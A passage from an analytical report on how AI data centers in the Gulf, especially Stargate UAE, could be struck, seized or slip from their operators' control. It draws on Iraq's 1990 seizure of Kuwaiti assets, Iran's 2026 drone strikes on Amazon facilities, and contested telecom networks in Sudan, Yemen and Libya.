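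Based on this new evidence, Steel found that Iraqi Airways had controlled the aircraft since August 9 and knew they belonged to someone else. Iraqi Airways therefore had to prove that the four planes would have been destroyed at Mosul anyway, and it could not. In the last judgment, *Kuwait Airways Corporation v Iraqi Airways Company* (Steel, 2007), Steel awarded about $64 million more in Iraqi Airways' absence.

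Kuwait Airways had trouble collecting the money. Its lawyer claimed to have judgments worth more than $1 billion and threatened to seize any new Iraqi plane that flew abroad (MEED, *Resolution to airlines dispute in sight after long haul*). The risk of seizure kept Iraqi Airways off many international routes (Aviation Week, *Iraq settles legal claim with Kuwait and plans new joint venture airline*), and in 2010 Iraq even began dissolving the airline (MEED, *Kuwait accepts $500m Iraqi settlement*, 2012). The two sides settled in 2012 for $500 million, less than half of the $1.2 billion Kuwait Airways said it was owed. Kuwait's parliament ratified the deal in January 2013 (Al Arabiya, *Deal approved between Kuwaiti & Iraqi national carriers*).

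The judgments had practical value because an airline has to send its planes to other countries, where courts can seize them. Captured AI chips could stay in the captor's country for their whole working lives, so their legal owner might have to try to seize the captor's ships, bank accounts or other property abroad instead.

### Kuwait's overseas funds

Kuwait had invested much of its oil money abroad, partly through the Kuwait Investment Office in London. French's *Inside the Kuwait Investment Office* put the investments at $60 billion or more. Iraq now controlled the ministries that owned this money and could have tried to move it by giving orders in Kuwait's name.

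President George H. W. Bush froze Kuwait's assets less than 12 hours after news of the invasion broke, according to MEES's *Industrialized Countries Move Quickly to Freeze Kuwaiti Assets* (1990). Kuwait's government had asked him to. Bush's *Executive Order 12723* (1990) covered the property of Kuwait's government "or any entity purporting to be" that government, so a puppet regime could not take the assets either. The Bank of England froze Kuwaiti assets in Britain the same day.

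At first the freeze also kept the rightful owner from using the assets. Kuwait's finance minister had hastily signed a letter on August 2 giving managers outside the country control of the state's funds. *Hong Kong freezing of Kuwaiti and Iraqi assets* (1990), a British government file, shows that an official in Hong Kong questioned the letter because it did not name the witness and someone else seemed to have written the date. The Bank of England did not accept the letter. The doubts were reasonable because a forged letter from occupied Kuwait might have looked much the same.

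At first, the Bank of England had to approve every transaction the investment office made. On August 17, Kentfield (1990), a Bank official, wrote to the office about permissions that would let it trade in London much as before. In the United States, the Treasury had issued 158 licenses to Kuwaiti state bodies by late January, some covering the exiled government's expenses (Bush, 1991, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on the National Emergency*).

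The investments earned an estimated $150 million a week, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kuwaiti Assets Are Back in Business*. The exiled government promised Turkey $3 billion a year from this money for keeping Iraqi oil out of its pipelines. It also pledged $2.7 billion to the campaign against Iraq, according to Business Review Weekly. Bush lifted the American freeze in July 1991, five months after liberation.

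Kuwait's legal claim to its planes was as good as its claim to its investments. It kept access to the investments because they were in countries that still recognized its government and acted within hours. If the United States or Britain had hesitated or recognized a different government, the money could have been stuck for years or gone to Iraq.

An AI operator's nearest equivalent is copies of its models and control of its administrator accounts, provided it keeps both outside the host state. It could close the accounts at least as quickly as the banks froze Kuwait's money. The finance minister's letter suggests that the operator should also decide, before an emergency, who may give such orders and how others can verify them.

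### The withdrawal and the bill

A coalition ground offensive drove the Iraqis out in the last week of February 1991. As they retreated, they set fire to some 700 oil wells, which burned an estimated 6 million barrels a day for nearly ten months, according to *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (Gaffey, 2022). The National (2022) reports that they blew up 750 wells. The figures may differ because some damaged wells gushed oil without catching fire. Kuwait says that at least 605 of its citizens are still missing.

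An army about to lose a captured site has little reason to leave it working. Iraq had months to wire Kuwait's oil wells with explosives, but an occupier could prepare a data center for demolition much faster because the equipment is concentrated in a few buildings.

In 1991 the Security Council created the UN Compensation Commission to pay for the damage. The Council had already ruled that Iraq was liable, so claimants had to prove only the amount of their loss and that the invasion had directly caused it. Nearly all of them had to apply through a government. The commission received about 2.7 million claims totaling $352 billion and awarded $52.4 billion, about 15% of the amount claimed.

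| Who claimed, and for what | Successful claims | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| People forced to leave Iraq or Kuwait | 852,499 | $3.15 billion |
| People seriously injured, or who lost or had an injured close relative | 3,935 | $13.4 million |
| Individuals with losses up to $100,000 | 672,519 | $5.19 billion |
| Individuals with larger losses | 10,673 | $3.52 billion |
| Companies and state enterprises | 3,703 | $26.42 billion |
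| Governments and international organizations | 290 | $14.09 billion |

The largest award, $14.7 billion, went to the state-owned Kuwait Petroleum Corporation for the burning wells, according to The Daily Tribune's *Iraq pays last chunk of $52.4 billion Gulf War reparations*. Companies and state enterprises that did not claim through Kuwait received only about $2.4 billion in total, including $633 million for those that claimed through the United States.

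Iraq paid through a levy on its oil exports. The rate started at 30%, fell to 5% in 2003, and ended at 3%. Payments stopped for more than three years while Iraq fought the Islamic State. The commission made the last payment, of $629 million, on January 13, 2022.

The commission paid individuals first, so a company with a large claim received no more than $100,000 before October 2000. It added no interest and did not reimburse the cost of preparing a claim. American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1991 and 2022, so Iraq's last payments bought about half of what the same sum would have bought when it caused the damage.

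Even this slow, partial compensation required unusual conditions. Iraq had lost the war and accepted liability, and it had oil exports that the UN could tax. The operator of a captured AI campus could not count on any of these conditions, and its chips would have been obsolete for decades by the time the money came.

### Why Iran could not easily do the same

Iraqi tanks drove across a flat desert border into Kuwait and reached the capital, about 60 miles away, within hours. Iran has no land border with the UAE, and the city of Abu Dhabi is about 150 miles across the Gulf from the Iranian coast. An overland Iranian invasion would in practice have to cross Iraq and Saudi Arabia.

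To occupy Abu Dhabi from the sea, Iran would have to land thousands of troops and supply them by ship for as long as they stayed. Its navy has never had enough landing ships for an operation on that scale, and the ships would be easy targets for Emirati and American aircraft. In 1971 Iran did take three small islands claimed by Sharjah and Ras al-Khaimah, but those were close to its coast and had almost no defenders.

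A raid on a single campus would need fewer troops but could not remove much equipment. One rack of Nvidia's GB300 systems weighs more than a ton, and a 200 MW cluster would probably need over a thousand racks. Destroying the racks would be much easier than taking them home, and Iran can destroy them with missiles and drones, which it has used against the UAE in the present war.

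## The war with Iran in 2026: data centers struck, threatened and redesigned

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at the Gulf states that host American forces. Within three days its drones had damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) described the attacks as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war.

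Amazon lost the use of these sites, and some of its customers lost their data permanently. But no operator appears to have lost control of a Gulf data center to another party during the war. Control could still change hands without an invasion, for example if foreign engineers left or the host country's army took over the gate.

### The strikes on Amazon

Amazon's messages to customers give the most exact times. "Objects" struck one of its Emirati data centers and started a fire at about 4:30 p.m. local time (4:30 a.m. Pacific) on March 1, according to a message quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Amazon first reported trouble in Bahrain at 8:56 a.m. local time on March 2, according to its log, as copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). A drone had landed close to a data center there.

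*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, places the Emirati strikes before sunrise on March 1 and the Bahraini damage later that morning. This timing may come from misreading the Pacific times in Amazon's log as local time. But the log shows only when Amazon noticed a fault in Bahrain, so the drone there could have landed earlier.

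The zones of a cloud region are supposed to back one another up. The drones disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, causing many customers' recovery plans to fail, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The attacks disrupted about 60 Amazon services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, which in turn disrupted banking, payment and delivery apps. On the morning of March 2, Amazon expected repairs to take at least a day. By evening it was advising customers to move their work out of the Middle East.

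Bahrain fared worse in April. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report of a new strike on Amazon there, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company it did not name. Amazon lost a second availability zone in Bahrain that month, and its whole Bahrain cloud region went offline. The database company MongoDB warned customers that they could not change, back up or move their work hosted there (*Impaired Cluster Operations*).

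Other claimed hits are harder to confirm. On April 2 the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which runs Iran's main missile program, claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). The trade publication Capacity reports the Oracle strike as fact, but Oracle does not appear to have confirmed it. In July the Guards claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed an Amazon data center in Bahrain, but *Renewed Attack*, an article on the IT news site it-daily, found no independent confirmation.

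On September 15 Amazon told customers that it could not restore anything they had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. It was still working on the rest of the UAE region and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027 (Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026)). Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work between the first strike and the April outage, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. They had about a month, much longer than any employer in Kuwait had in 1990.

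Iran's aims help explain why none of this transferred control. The Iranian news agency Fars claimed that Iran struck the Bahrain site to find out how such sites supported enemy forces. The RUSI analysts doubted that Iran knew whether the buildings held any military work. They thought it more likely that Iran wanted to cause disruption, scare off investors and make it riskier to help the United States. Iran could do all of that by breaking the machines, without seizing them.

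### Threats against the companies

Iran widened its threats as the war went on. On March 11 the news agency Tasnim published a list of "new targets" that included Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud sites, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak's summary of an Al Jazeera report. On March 31 the Guards threatened 18 companies, accusing them of helping to plan and monitor American strikes. Seventeen were American, and the other was G42, the landlord of Stargate UAE (UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*).

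In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a potential target. It included a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site's location near Al Dhafra Air Base was not public knowledge, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has attacked it during the war, so a missile aimed at the base could damage the campus.

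Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, has since used threats against data centers to try to deter a new attack on Iran. In October he threatened cables, data centers and AI sites in seven Gulf countries if the United States and Israel resumed the war, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, which cited *The Guardian*. He repeated the threat in a CNN interview published on November 29 (IBTimes UK, *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres*). "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*), but he named no particular site.

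Andreas Krieg, who teaches security studies at King's College London, thought the October threat was aimed at the Gulf governments as much as at Washington. It gives those governments a reason to argue against a new American attack. Rezaei also predicted an American crash worse than the one in 1929. About six analysts consulted by CNN considered that implausible (Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*), but they did expect large and sustained attacks to seriously harm the Gulf's own economies.

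### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. In September, six people familiar with the project described unannounced changes to Reuters. Instead of one 10-square-mile campus, the UAE would probably build a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering putting some of them underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The new design also included drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

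The first phase would go ahead at the original site with some added protection. G42 said that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviewed the details. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or what the changes would cost.

Dispersal should limit what the operators could lose to one missile or one hostile guard force, but it would also give them more gates and local authorities to deal with. Most of the UAE's mountains are in the north and east, in emirates such as Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, which have their own rulers and police. A site there might be safer from drones but still depend on a second ruling family. Building underground has a similar drawback, because guards who can easily defend a tunnel with one or two entrances can just as easily close it to the operators.

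### The war since the spring

A ceasefire in April halted the main fighting, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran threatens US data centers in Middle East*. The two sides reached a 14-point agreement in June, but it soon broke down when Iran fired on tankers. Iran is still blocking the Strait of Hormuz and has set seven conditions for reopening it, including an end to the American naval blockade. American forces still occasionally strike Iranian targets, though in November President Trump called a return to full war "highly unlikely" (IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*).

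Saudi Arabia is now under heavier attack than the UAE. Its fight with the Houthis resumed in July after four fairly quiet years. In October an attack on Riyadh's main airport killed at least 13 people and injured more than 300, according to Fakti.bg's *Saudi Arabia intercepts missile headed towards Riyadh*, which cited the Associated Press. The Houthis have also attacked a refinery and a gas plant and claim to have hit power stations. On December 1 Saudi forces shot down two cruise missiles headed for the Riyadh region and six drones over the oil-producing Eastern Province (Khaama Press' *Saudi Arabia Intercepts Two Houthi Missiles Targeting Riyadh*).

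Two days later, debris from another missile tore a hole in an office tower and wounded four people. It was the first attack to hit the center of the capital (Al-Monitor's *Attack hits centre of Saudi capital for first time in Houthi war* (2026)). The Saudi-led coalition announced another interception over the region early on December 4 (Hürriyet Daily News' *Saudi coalition intercepts Houthi missile over Riyadh, vows response*).

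### Loss of use and loss of control

Amazon kept its legal title and decided what to repair and when to advise customers to leave. It came closest to losing control on the first day of the strikes, when the Emirati fire department shut off the power and the backup generators at the burning data center. Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, so for some hours a local authority decided whether the machines ran. Any fire department might have done the same, and nobody accuses this one of wanting the servers. But the shutdown shows that a host country can take control of a data center's power in an emergency without a decree, and that the operator will probably comply.

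Iran has shown more interest in keeping American equipment when it was small enough to take. It reportedly described seized Starlink terminals, the portable dishes for SpaceX's satellite internet service, as "legitimate spoils," thereby claiming to own them. In occupied territory, the Hague Regulations of 1907 let an army seize privately owned communications equipment but require it to return the equipment and pay compensation once there is peace. An invader that called AI chips spoils would presumably be refusing to do either.

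SpaceX can make a stolen terminal nearly useless by blocking it from the network. AI chips don't need such a network, so a captor with enough skilled people could use them for its own models. However, Iran has had no troops at a Gulf data center, and its missiles can only damage the chips.

### Foreign staff leave

If fighting resumed, American companies might withdraw their engineers from the Gulf. They could keep running the software from abroad, but someone on site would have to replace failed parts. At Stargate, staff from G42's subsidiary Khazna would probably do this, following the operators' instructions at first. If repairing a serious fault then required full access to the systems, OpenAI and Oracle would have to give Khazna's staff administrator passwords or leave the cluster idle. Once Khazna's staff could run the cluster alone, G42 could decide what ran on it.

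Damage to cables could speed this up. Codrean, of the German consultancy EUROATLAS, told CNN that without reliable connections, even a fully powered data center could become an isolated collection of hardware. Its operator abroad would be cut off, but a local team in the building could still use it. More than 90% of the data capacity between Europe and Asia runs through cables in the Red Sea, where the Houthis are fighting. Rezaei has also threatened the region's cables.

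No operator appears to have handed a site to a local partner in 2026. Amazon said it was putting its staff's safety first while working with local authorities, and it stayed in charge of the recovery. But Amazon had no local landlord like G42 that could take over, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen at Stargate.

An operator could prevent a gradual handover by keeping the keys that unlock its models outside the country and setting the cluster to stop if it lost contact for too long. But a ship's anchor that cut an undersea cable could then shut down a healthy cluster. Keeping a few volunteers on site would avoid this, though they could be trapped there, like the technicians at Kabkan.

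### The host's soldiers take over the gate

The UAE may already have taken the first step toward military control of the campus by planning air defenses for it. Interceptor crews need a secure area around them, and the officer responsible for that area might require security checks for foreign engineers so that he knew who was inside. He might also close the site during alerts, and after a strike he could keep it closed until his own experts had searched for unexploded weapons. Each rule would be reasonable, but together they would let the army decide who entered and when.

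Such an arrangement might outlast the emergency. The Emirati head of cyber security already wants data centers treated as "sovereign assets," and the RUSI analysts expect more governments to consider requiring physical protection for sites that foreign companies run. The companies have little reason to refuse, because fences and security cameras can't stop a drone. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, suggested that expanding in the Middle East might require missile defense for data centers.

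The operators could limit the army's role by agreeing in advance that soldiers would stay outside the buildings and that a named civilian official would settle disputes over access. American troops could also defend the site. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, proposed in 2025 that Congress make American companies building data centers in the Gulf pay $3 billion a year toward their defense (Parkiet, *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej*, 2025). American troops would make an Emirati takeover much less likely, but they would also give Iran a better argument that the site was a military target.

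### The host claims computing for the war

A government might want the machines themselves if the war destroyed enough computing elsewhere. Gulf states require companies to keep sensitive data inside their borders, according to Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, a Vietnamese summary of an article in *Responsible Statecraft*. So if a strike disabled a bank's data center, the bank could not move all its data to Europe. The government could ask the remaining operators to make room, then order them to serve hospitals, banks and the army first, and finally choose their customers for them. Operators would care more about whether they could refuse such an order than about its legal form.

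A large AI cluster would be a poor substitute for an ordinary data center, because its expensive chips are built to run AI models rather than process a bank's records. It would be more useful to the army. Kahn noted that, according to several news organizations, the American military used Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. A Gulf government under missile attack might want to use the nearest cluster in the same way, perhaps for purposes that OpenAI had not approved.

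No Gulf government is publicly known to have made such a claim in 2026, even when two of Amazon's three Emirati zones were down. One likely reason is that customers could move less sensitive work abroad. Frederic Schneider, of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs, proposes that Gulf states keep copies of important data outside the region under their own legal control. This would further reduce the need to take over local machines. The UAE can also afford to buy computing capacity, and it would risk a great deal by seizing American property while it needed American interceptors. The claim would be more tempting if Washington had already cut off those supplies.

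### Insurers or investors pull out

Commercial property insurance usually excludes war damage, so a data center in the Gulf needs special cover or a government guarantee. If insurers refused to renew that cover, lenders could demand repayment and the foreign owner might look for a buyer. Few private companies would buy a data center within range of Iranian drones, but the host country's sovereign wealth fund might, probably at a low price, and could then bring in a new operator.

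Rising insurance and security costs could lead companies to consider moving to Singapore or India, according to Tiền Phong. But no Gulf government appears to have bought out an American data center because of the war. Amazon plans to replace its damaged equipment in the UAE and has promised to stay in Bahrain long term. Natasha Ahmed, of the Atlantic Council, expects the Gulf's wealth funds to keep attracting leading technology companies despite the danger.

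At Stargate, G42 already pays for the buildings, so a buyout would mostly cover the chips and the right to run them. The US government could probably block that sale through its control of chip exports. It would have more trouble stopping a slow withdrawal in which the Americans kept legal ownership, stopped sending replacements and let G42 use what was left. Either would take months, so the operator would have time to remove its models first.

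### The host government falls

Defeat or repeated attacks could also turn people against a ruler. A royal family would most likely replace him with a relative, who would have good reasons to keep the American partners. It would be worse for an operator if soldiers and guards stopped obeying anyone, as happened in Iran in 1979.

The war so far is evidence that governments in the region do not collapse easily. Iran lost its supreme leader and several senior commanders in the opening attack, but its system of government survived. Killing a ruler with missiles does not give his opponents an organization that could replace him. All six Gulf ruling families are still in power after nine months, though none has suffered anything comparable.

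Bahrain is the most vulnerable of the six because it is running short of money and has a history of mass protest. But Amazon's cloud region there has been offline since April, so a revolutionary government would inherit damaged or idle buildings. An uprising would matter more to operators in Saudi Arabia or the UAE, but those governments are much better able to pay their soldiers.

### Three data centers out of 233

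One argument for worrying less about the war is that Iran hit only three of the Gulf's roughly 233 data centers in March, and the system absorbed the damage. Johnson, a blogger strongly critical of American policy, repeats this argument in *Iran Has Found the AI Bubble's Pressure Point* in order to attack it, but gives no source for the total. The research firm Arizton counts only about 115 existing data centers in the six Gulf monarchies. The higher figure may include planned or very small sites. On either count, Iran hit less than 3% of them.

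Continued investment is stronger evidence for the relaxed view than the count is. By Johnson's own account, Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to the UAE, and Amazon is putting more than $5.3 billion into a new Saudi cloud region. Companies can delay or cancel these commitments, and some predate the war. Still, if executives had concluded the Gulf was unusable, at least one large company would probably have said so by now.

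The count is misleading because it gives a small telephone company's server room the same weight as a gigawatt campus. The three strikes in March disabled two of Amazon's three Emirati zones, and one more in April was probably enough to put its Bahrain region completely out of service. The 3% figure also doesn't measure how well the Gulf's defenses work, since nobody outside Iran knows how many drones it aimed at data centers.

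AI computing will be far more concentrated than ordinary cloud services. If the UAE's other data centers kept using as much electricity as they did in 2025, Stargate's first 200 MW at full load would account for more than a third of the country's data center electricity use. The full gigawatt would account for about three quarters, even though Stargate might count as only one site in a list of 233 data centers.

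Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data center fully offline. Such damage would leave most of the chips intact for whoever repaired the cooling, which would probably be G42 if the American engineers had gone home.

The redesign would reduce this concentration only in its later phases. The first gigawatt is apparently still being built at a single site next to Al Dhafra, where most of the country's AI computing would share one gate, one power supply and one landlord.

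## Divided control during civil conflict: telecom networks in Sudan, Yemen and Libya

Sudan's phone companies had also concentrated their most important equipment in the capital, Khartoum. In April 2023 a civil war broke out between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), and the RSF came to hold the companies' main data centers. The companies still employed the engineers, and the army-backed government, which had moved to Port Sudan, still issued the licenses. In February 2024 the RSF apparently used the data centers to cut off service to almost 30 million people, many of them in areas the army held.

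### Khartoum's data centers in the first months of the war

Two of Sudan's three mobile operators were foreign. Zain Sudan belongs to a Kuwaiti group and had 16.4 million subscribers before the war, 48% of the market, according to the business news site AGBI. MTN is South African. The third operator, Sudani, is part of Sudatel, which the Sudanese government partly owns. *Internet Lifeline Sudan* (Lanfranchi, Yassien and Elmurtada, 2024) notes that most of the infrastructure belonged to Sudatel and a smaller Sudanese company, so the foreign operators depended on both.

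For months the network worked well outside the western region of Darfur. The country's main data center ran without interruption in a battle zone, and technicians could still get fuel to many phone towers. Lanfranchi and colleagues suggest that both armies may have wanted to preserve a network they used themselves.

When the RSF seized Sudatel's data center, it released a video saying it was protecting the building from bombs. A speaker in the video listed some of the data inside, including records from the interior ministry, the civil registry and several banks. Mohamed Hasan, an IT expert quoted in Radio Dabanga's *RSF seize Sudan telecoms, data safety in question*, doubted that the RSF could read the data, because only authorized employees had access. That restriction would protect the data only if those employees could refuse an order from armed men. Hasan was more worried that someone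 would destroy the storage devices.

### The shutdown of February 2024

The dispute was about Darfur, which the RSF largely controlled and where service had been down for months. The RSF accused the army of cutting it off. Zain Sudan's chief executive, al-Fateh Erwa, attributed the outage to wrecked towers, sabotaged cables and power cuts, according to Sudan Tribune's *RSF shut down Sudan’s telecoms network* (2024). He said Zain had asked the RSF for fuel and for protection for its repair crews, and that the RSF had agreed but not followed through. Some Sudanese civil society groups doubted that the faults were purely technical.

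RSF soldiers threatened a national blackout unless engineers restored service to Darfur, according to sources cited in Polity's *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* (2024). An RSF source denied any involvement. MTN and Sudatel went offline at about 4:15 p.m. on February 2, according to internet traffic data cited by Global Voices, and Zain followed on February 7.

Accounts differ on how the RSF cut service. A report on allAfrica describes soldiers raiding all three companies' main switches and ordering the engineers at gunpoint to shut off service. They brought their own technicians to check that the engineers obeyed. The report dates the raids to February 4, which is too late to explain the outages at MTN and Sudatel. Erwa said the RSF cut Zain's service by turning off the generators that powered its central customer database. Both accounts could be true, but of different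 companies.

The RSF thus controlled the buildings and their power supply, and could threaten any engineers on site. It could stop service even in Port Sudan, where the government was based. But it could not repair Darfur's network without the companies' crews, and nothing suggests that it could have run the national network with its own technicians. The government controlled the undersea cables, which come ashore at Port Sudan, but could not turn the Khartoum sites back on. However, the digital rights group Access Now, cited in Amnesty International's *Sudan* (2024), found that the army and the RSF had each shut down the internet in areas held by the other.

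### Rebuilding from Port Sudan

The companies had backup systems only in Khartoum, according to engineers quoted by Sudan Tribune. Sudani engineers therefore set up a temporary data center in Port Sudan and restored service to most cities on February 12, ten days after the shutdown began (Sudan Tribune's *Sudan’s internet partially restored* (2024)).

Zain also built a new data center there. Zain's American software supplier, CSG, claimed in a press release that the two companies had rebuilt the wireless business in less than 21 days (ANSA's *Zain Sudan rebuilds wireless business in record time with CSG* (2024)). MTN took longer; its chief executive said the whole network had been down for about 50 days in the first half of 2024 (TimesLIVE's *MTN reports losses hit by naira devaluation and war in Sudan* (2024)).

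Zain had 5.2 million customers in Sudan at the end of March 2024 and 10 million three months later, according to Telecom Review. Zain's *2025 Highlights* (2026) reports 12.3 million by 2025, about three quarters of the prewar number. The shutdown explains only part of the drop, because the war had also driven about two million people out of the country.

The RSF's threat lost much of its force once the companies could run the network from Port Sudan, but the move made them more dependent on the army's side. Zain's temporary allocation of radio frequencies lasts until the end of 2028, and an undersea cable agreement it needs was still awaiting the regulator's signature in 2026 (Zain, *Regulatory Context*, 2026). Both may be routine, but they let the government pressure the company.

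Sudani could restore service in ten days because it had to replace only its central equipment. Its customers still had their phones, and many of its towers were still standing. An AI operator that lost a campus could not recover the same way, because most of what it would have to replace is the chips. It could move its models and customers to clusters in other countries, but only if those clusters had spare capacity.

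### Yemen: a network that kept running

The Houthis captured Yemen's capital, Sana'a, in 2014 and gained much fuller control of the network than the RSF did. They took over the communications ministry and YemenNet, the state company that had provided internet service to the whole country since 2001. Citizen Lab (2015), a Canadian research group, found that they kept YemenNet running and widened its censorship to cover a broad range of political content.

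The Houthis also took the telecom network's income. The rival government's information minister estimated it at about half a billion dollars a year, according to Alhurra's *Starlink and Yemen's Digital Sovereignty*. The New Arab's *How Houthis control Yemen's key digital infrastructure* cites estimates of more than $1 billion. Nobody independent seems to have checked either figure. Some of the money comes from a "war effort tax" on phone and internet bills. People in government-held areas also pay this tax, which helps fund the army fighting that government.

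Yemen's government launched its own internet company, AdenNet, from the southern port of Aden in 2018. In CircleID's *Escalating War in Yemen Dividing Country's Internet* (2018), Oracle internet analyst Doug Madory said global routing data showed the country's internet dividing along the battle lines. But the government could not realistically block YemenNet, because AdenNet did not cover even all of Aden, according to an interview published by the digital rights group SMEX. A later cable connection through Djibouti had only limited success.

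The Yemeni mobile company Sabafon split into two companies with the same name, one in Sana'a and one in Aden. Their customers cannot call each other, and Houthi missiles have badly damaged the Aden company's equipment, according to the Counter Extremism Project. MTN sold its Yemeni business in 2021, reportedly to an Omani group, although the government opposed the sale. The equipment stayed in Houthi territory, and the network went on operating from Sana'a under a new name.

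### Libya: splitting off half a network

The rebels who held eastern Libya in 2011 had phone towers and local engineers, but the central equipment was in Tripoli. Qaddafi's government had routed all calls through the capital, and in March it cut the east off. Rebel commanders had to signal to their troops with flags, according to *Rebels Hijack Gadhafi's Phone Network* (Coker and Levinson, 2011).

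Ousama Abushagur, a Libyan-American telecom executive living in Abu Dhabi, sketched a plan for a new network on March 6. His team raised a few million dollars, bought replacements for the missing equipment and rented satellite capacity for international calls. Egyptian customs delayed the team for a week. The team and engineers from Libyana, the state-owned mobile operator, opened the network on April 2. About 800,000 people could use it, though only a few hundred could call abroad (The National's *How Benghazi got back phone service*).

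The team also needed a list of customers. Coker and Levinson report that the team captured the database kept in Tripoli, but Abushagur told IT World Canada that the team had to rebuild the list. The Register's *Free Libyana* (2011) mentions captured "VLRs," the temporary customer records that local switches keep, which probably explains why the two accounts differ. The secret keys used to encrypt calls were still in Tripoli, so the engineers turned encryption off.

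The captor of an AI cluster could get around missing keys in a similar way, by erasing the operator's encrypted models and loading others.

The rebels also needed foreign suppliers. The Chinese company Huawei, which had helped build the original network, refused to sell to them. People familiar with the project said other suppliers would probably have refused too without support from the UAE and Qatar. A breakaway authority that wanted more AI chips would have a much harder time getting them because it would need an American export license.

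### Site, power, link and staff

In all three countries, the network needed a site, electricity, a link to the outside world and people who knew the system, so whoever controlled any one of these could stop it. Divided control is therefore more likely to cause an outage, or bargaining over one, than to give either side a working network.

| What one side holds | What it can do | Closest case | At an AI campus |
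|---|---|---|---|
| Site and power, but few willing staff | Stop service, damage equipment, make demands | RSF in Khartoum, 2024 | Switch off or remove the chips |
| Site, power, link and staff | Run, censor and tax the network | Houthis in Sana'a | Choose the users and what they run |
| Staff and link, but not the site | Rebuild elsewhere if it can get equipment | Sudani and Zain in Port Sudan | Move models and customers abroad, but lose the chips |
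| Local sites and staff, but no link or central records | Very little until it replaces them | Eastern Libya, 2011 | Run its own models on the chips |
| Link and central records, but not the local sites | Cut the other side off | Qaddafi's government in Tripoli | Cut off customers and engineers abroad |

In Khartoum, Zain's generators were at its data center, so the RSF captured both. A gigawatt campus gets its power from outside, so one faction could control the campus while another controlled its power supply. Any concession OpenAI and Oracle made to one faction could then anger the other or violate American sanctions.

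### Spreading a campus over several emirates

Lanfranchi and colleagues recommended decentralizing Sudan's network to make it harder to shut down. The reported plan to spread the Abu Dhabi campus over several sites could also make the campus harder to shut down, though the plan's main purpose is protection from missiles.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each local authority has a 1% chance per year of seizing or closing the site on its territory. An operator with one site has a 1% chance per year of losing everything. With five equal sites in five emirates, and if the risks are independent, it has about a 4.9% chance of losing at least one site and a one-in-ten-billion chance of losing all five in the same year. The average loss is 1% of capacity per year in both cases.

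The independence assumption is far too generous, because a federal requisition order could cover every site at once. Even a 0.1% annual chance of such an order would matter far more than the one-in-ten-billion figure. The sites might also share a landlord, a control room or a cable route. Many of the UAE's undersea cables come ashore in Fujairah, so a site in Abu Dhabi might already depend on a link through another emirate. In Sudan, phone companies' backups failed along with their main systems because the RSF controlled all of Khartoum's main data centers.

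The effect of losing a site also depends on whether the others can work without it. If each site served its own customers, losing one would reduce the operator's capacity by a fifth. If the operator linked all five to train a single model, any one local authority could interrupt the training, at least until the operator restarted it on the other four sites.

More local authorities would also mean more ordinary disputes. Each authority could ask for higher fees, local jobs or computing time in return for permits and police protection. These demands would be much more likely than an armed seizure, and an operator could usually settle them with money.

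### Why armed division of the UAE is unlikely

Sudan had two armies before the war because its government had built up the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) as a separate force with its own commander and income. In the UAE, by contrast, no emirate now has an army that could fight the federal one. The emirates agreed to merge their forces in 1976, although Dubai kept a partly separate force into the 1990s.

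Abu Dhabi has more than 90% of the UAE's oil and pays for much of the federal budget, so the poorer emirates would lose money by breaking away. Dubai is richer, but its economy depends on foreign companies and residents, who would leave if fighting started. Only about a tenth of the country's population are citizens, so foreigners do most of the work in every emirate.

In 1972, fighting over land between the emirates of Sharjah and Fujairah killed about 20 people before federal troops stepped in. The conflict stayed local, and the rulers have since settled their disputes without a war.

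Divided control is more plausible within Abu Dhabi, if a disputed succession split the guards, the police and the army. Having sites in other emirates would then help the operators. Dubai's police, for example, could keep a site there open while Abu Dhabi's ruling family settled the dispute. But if G42 were also the landlord in Dubai, a dispute over who could sign on G42's behalf would affect the sites in both emirates.

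## Quarrels between Gulf states: the blockade of Qatar and the Saudi–UAE dispute

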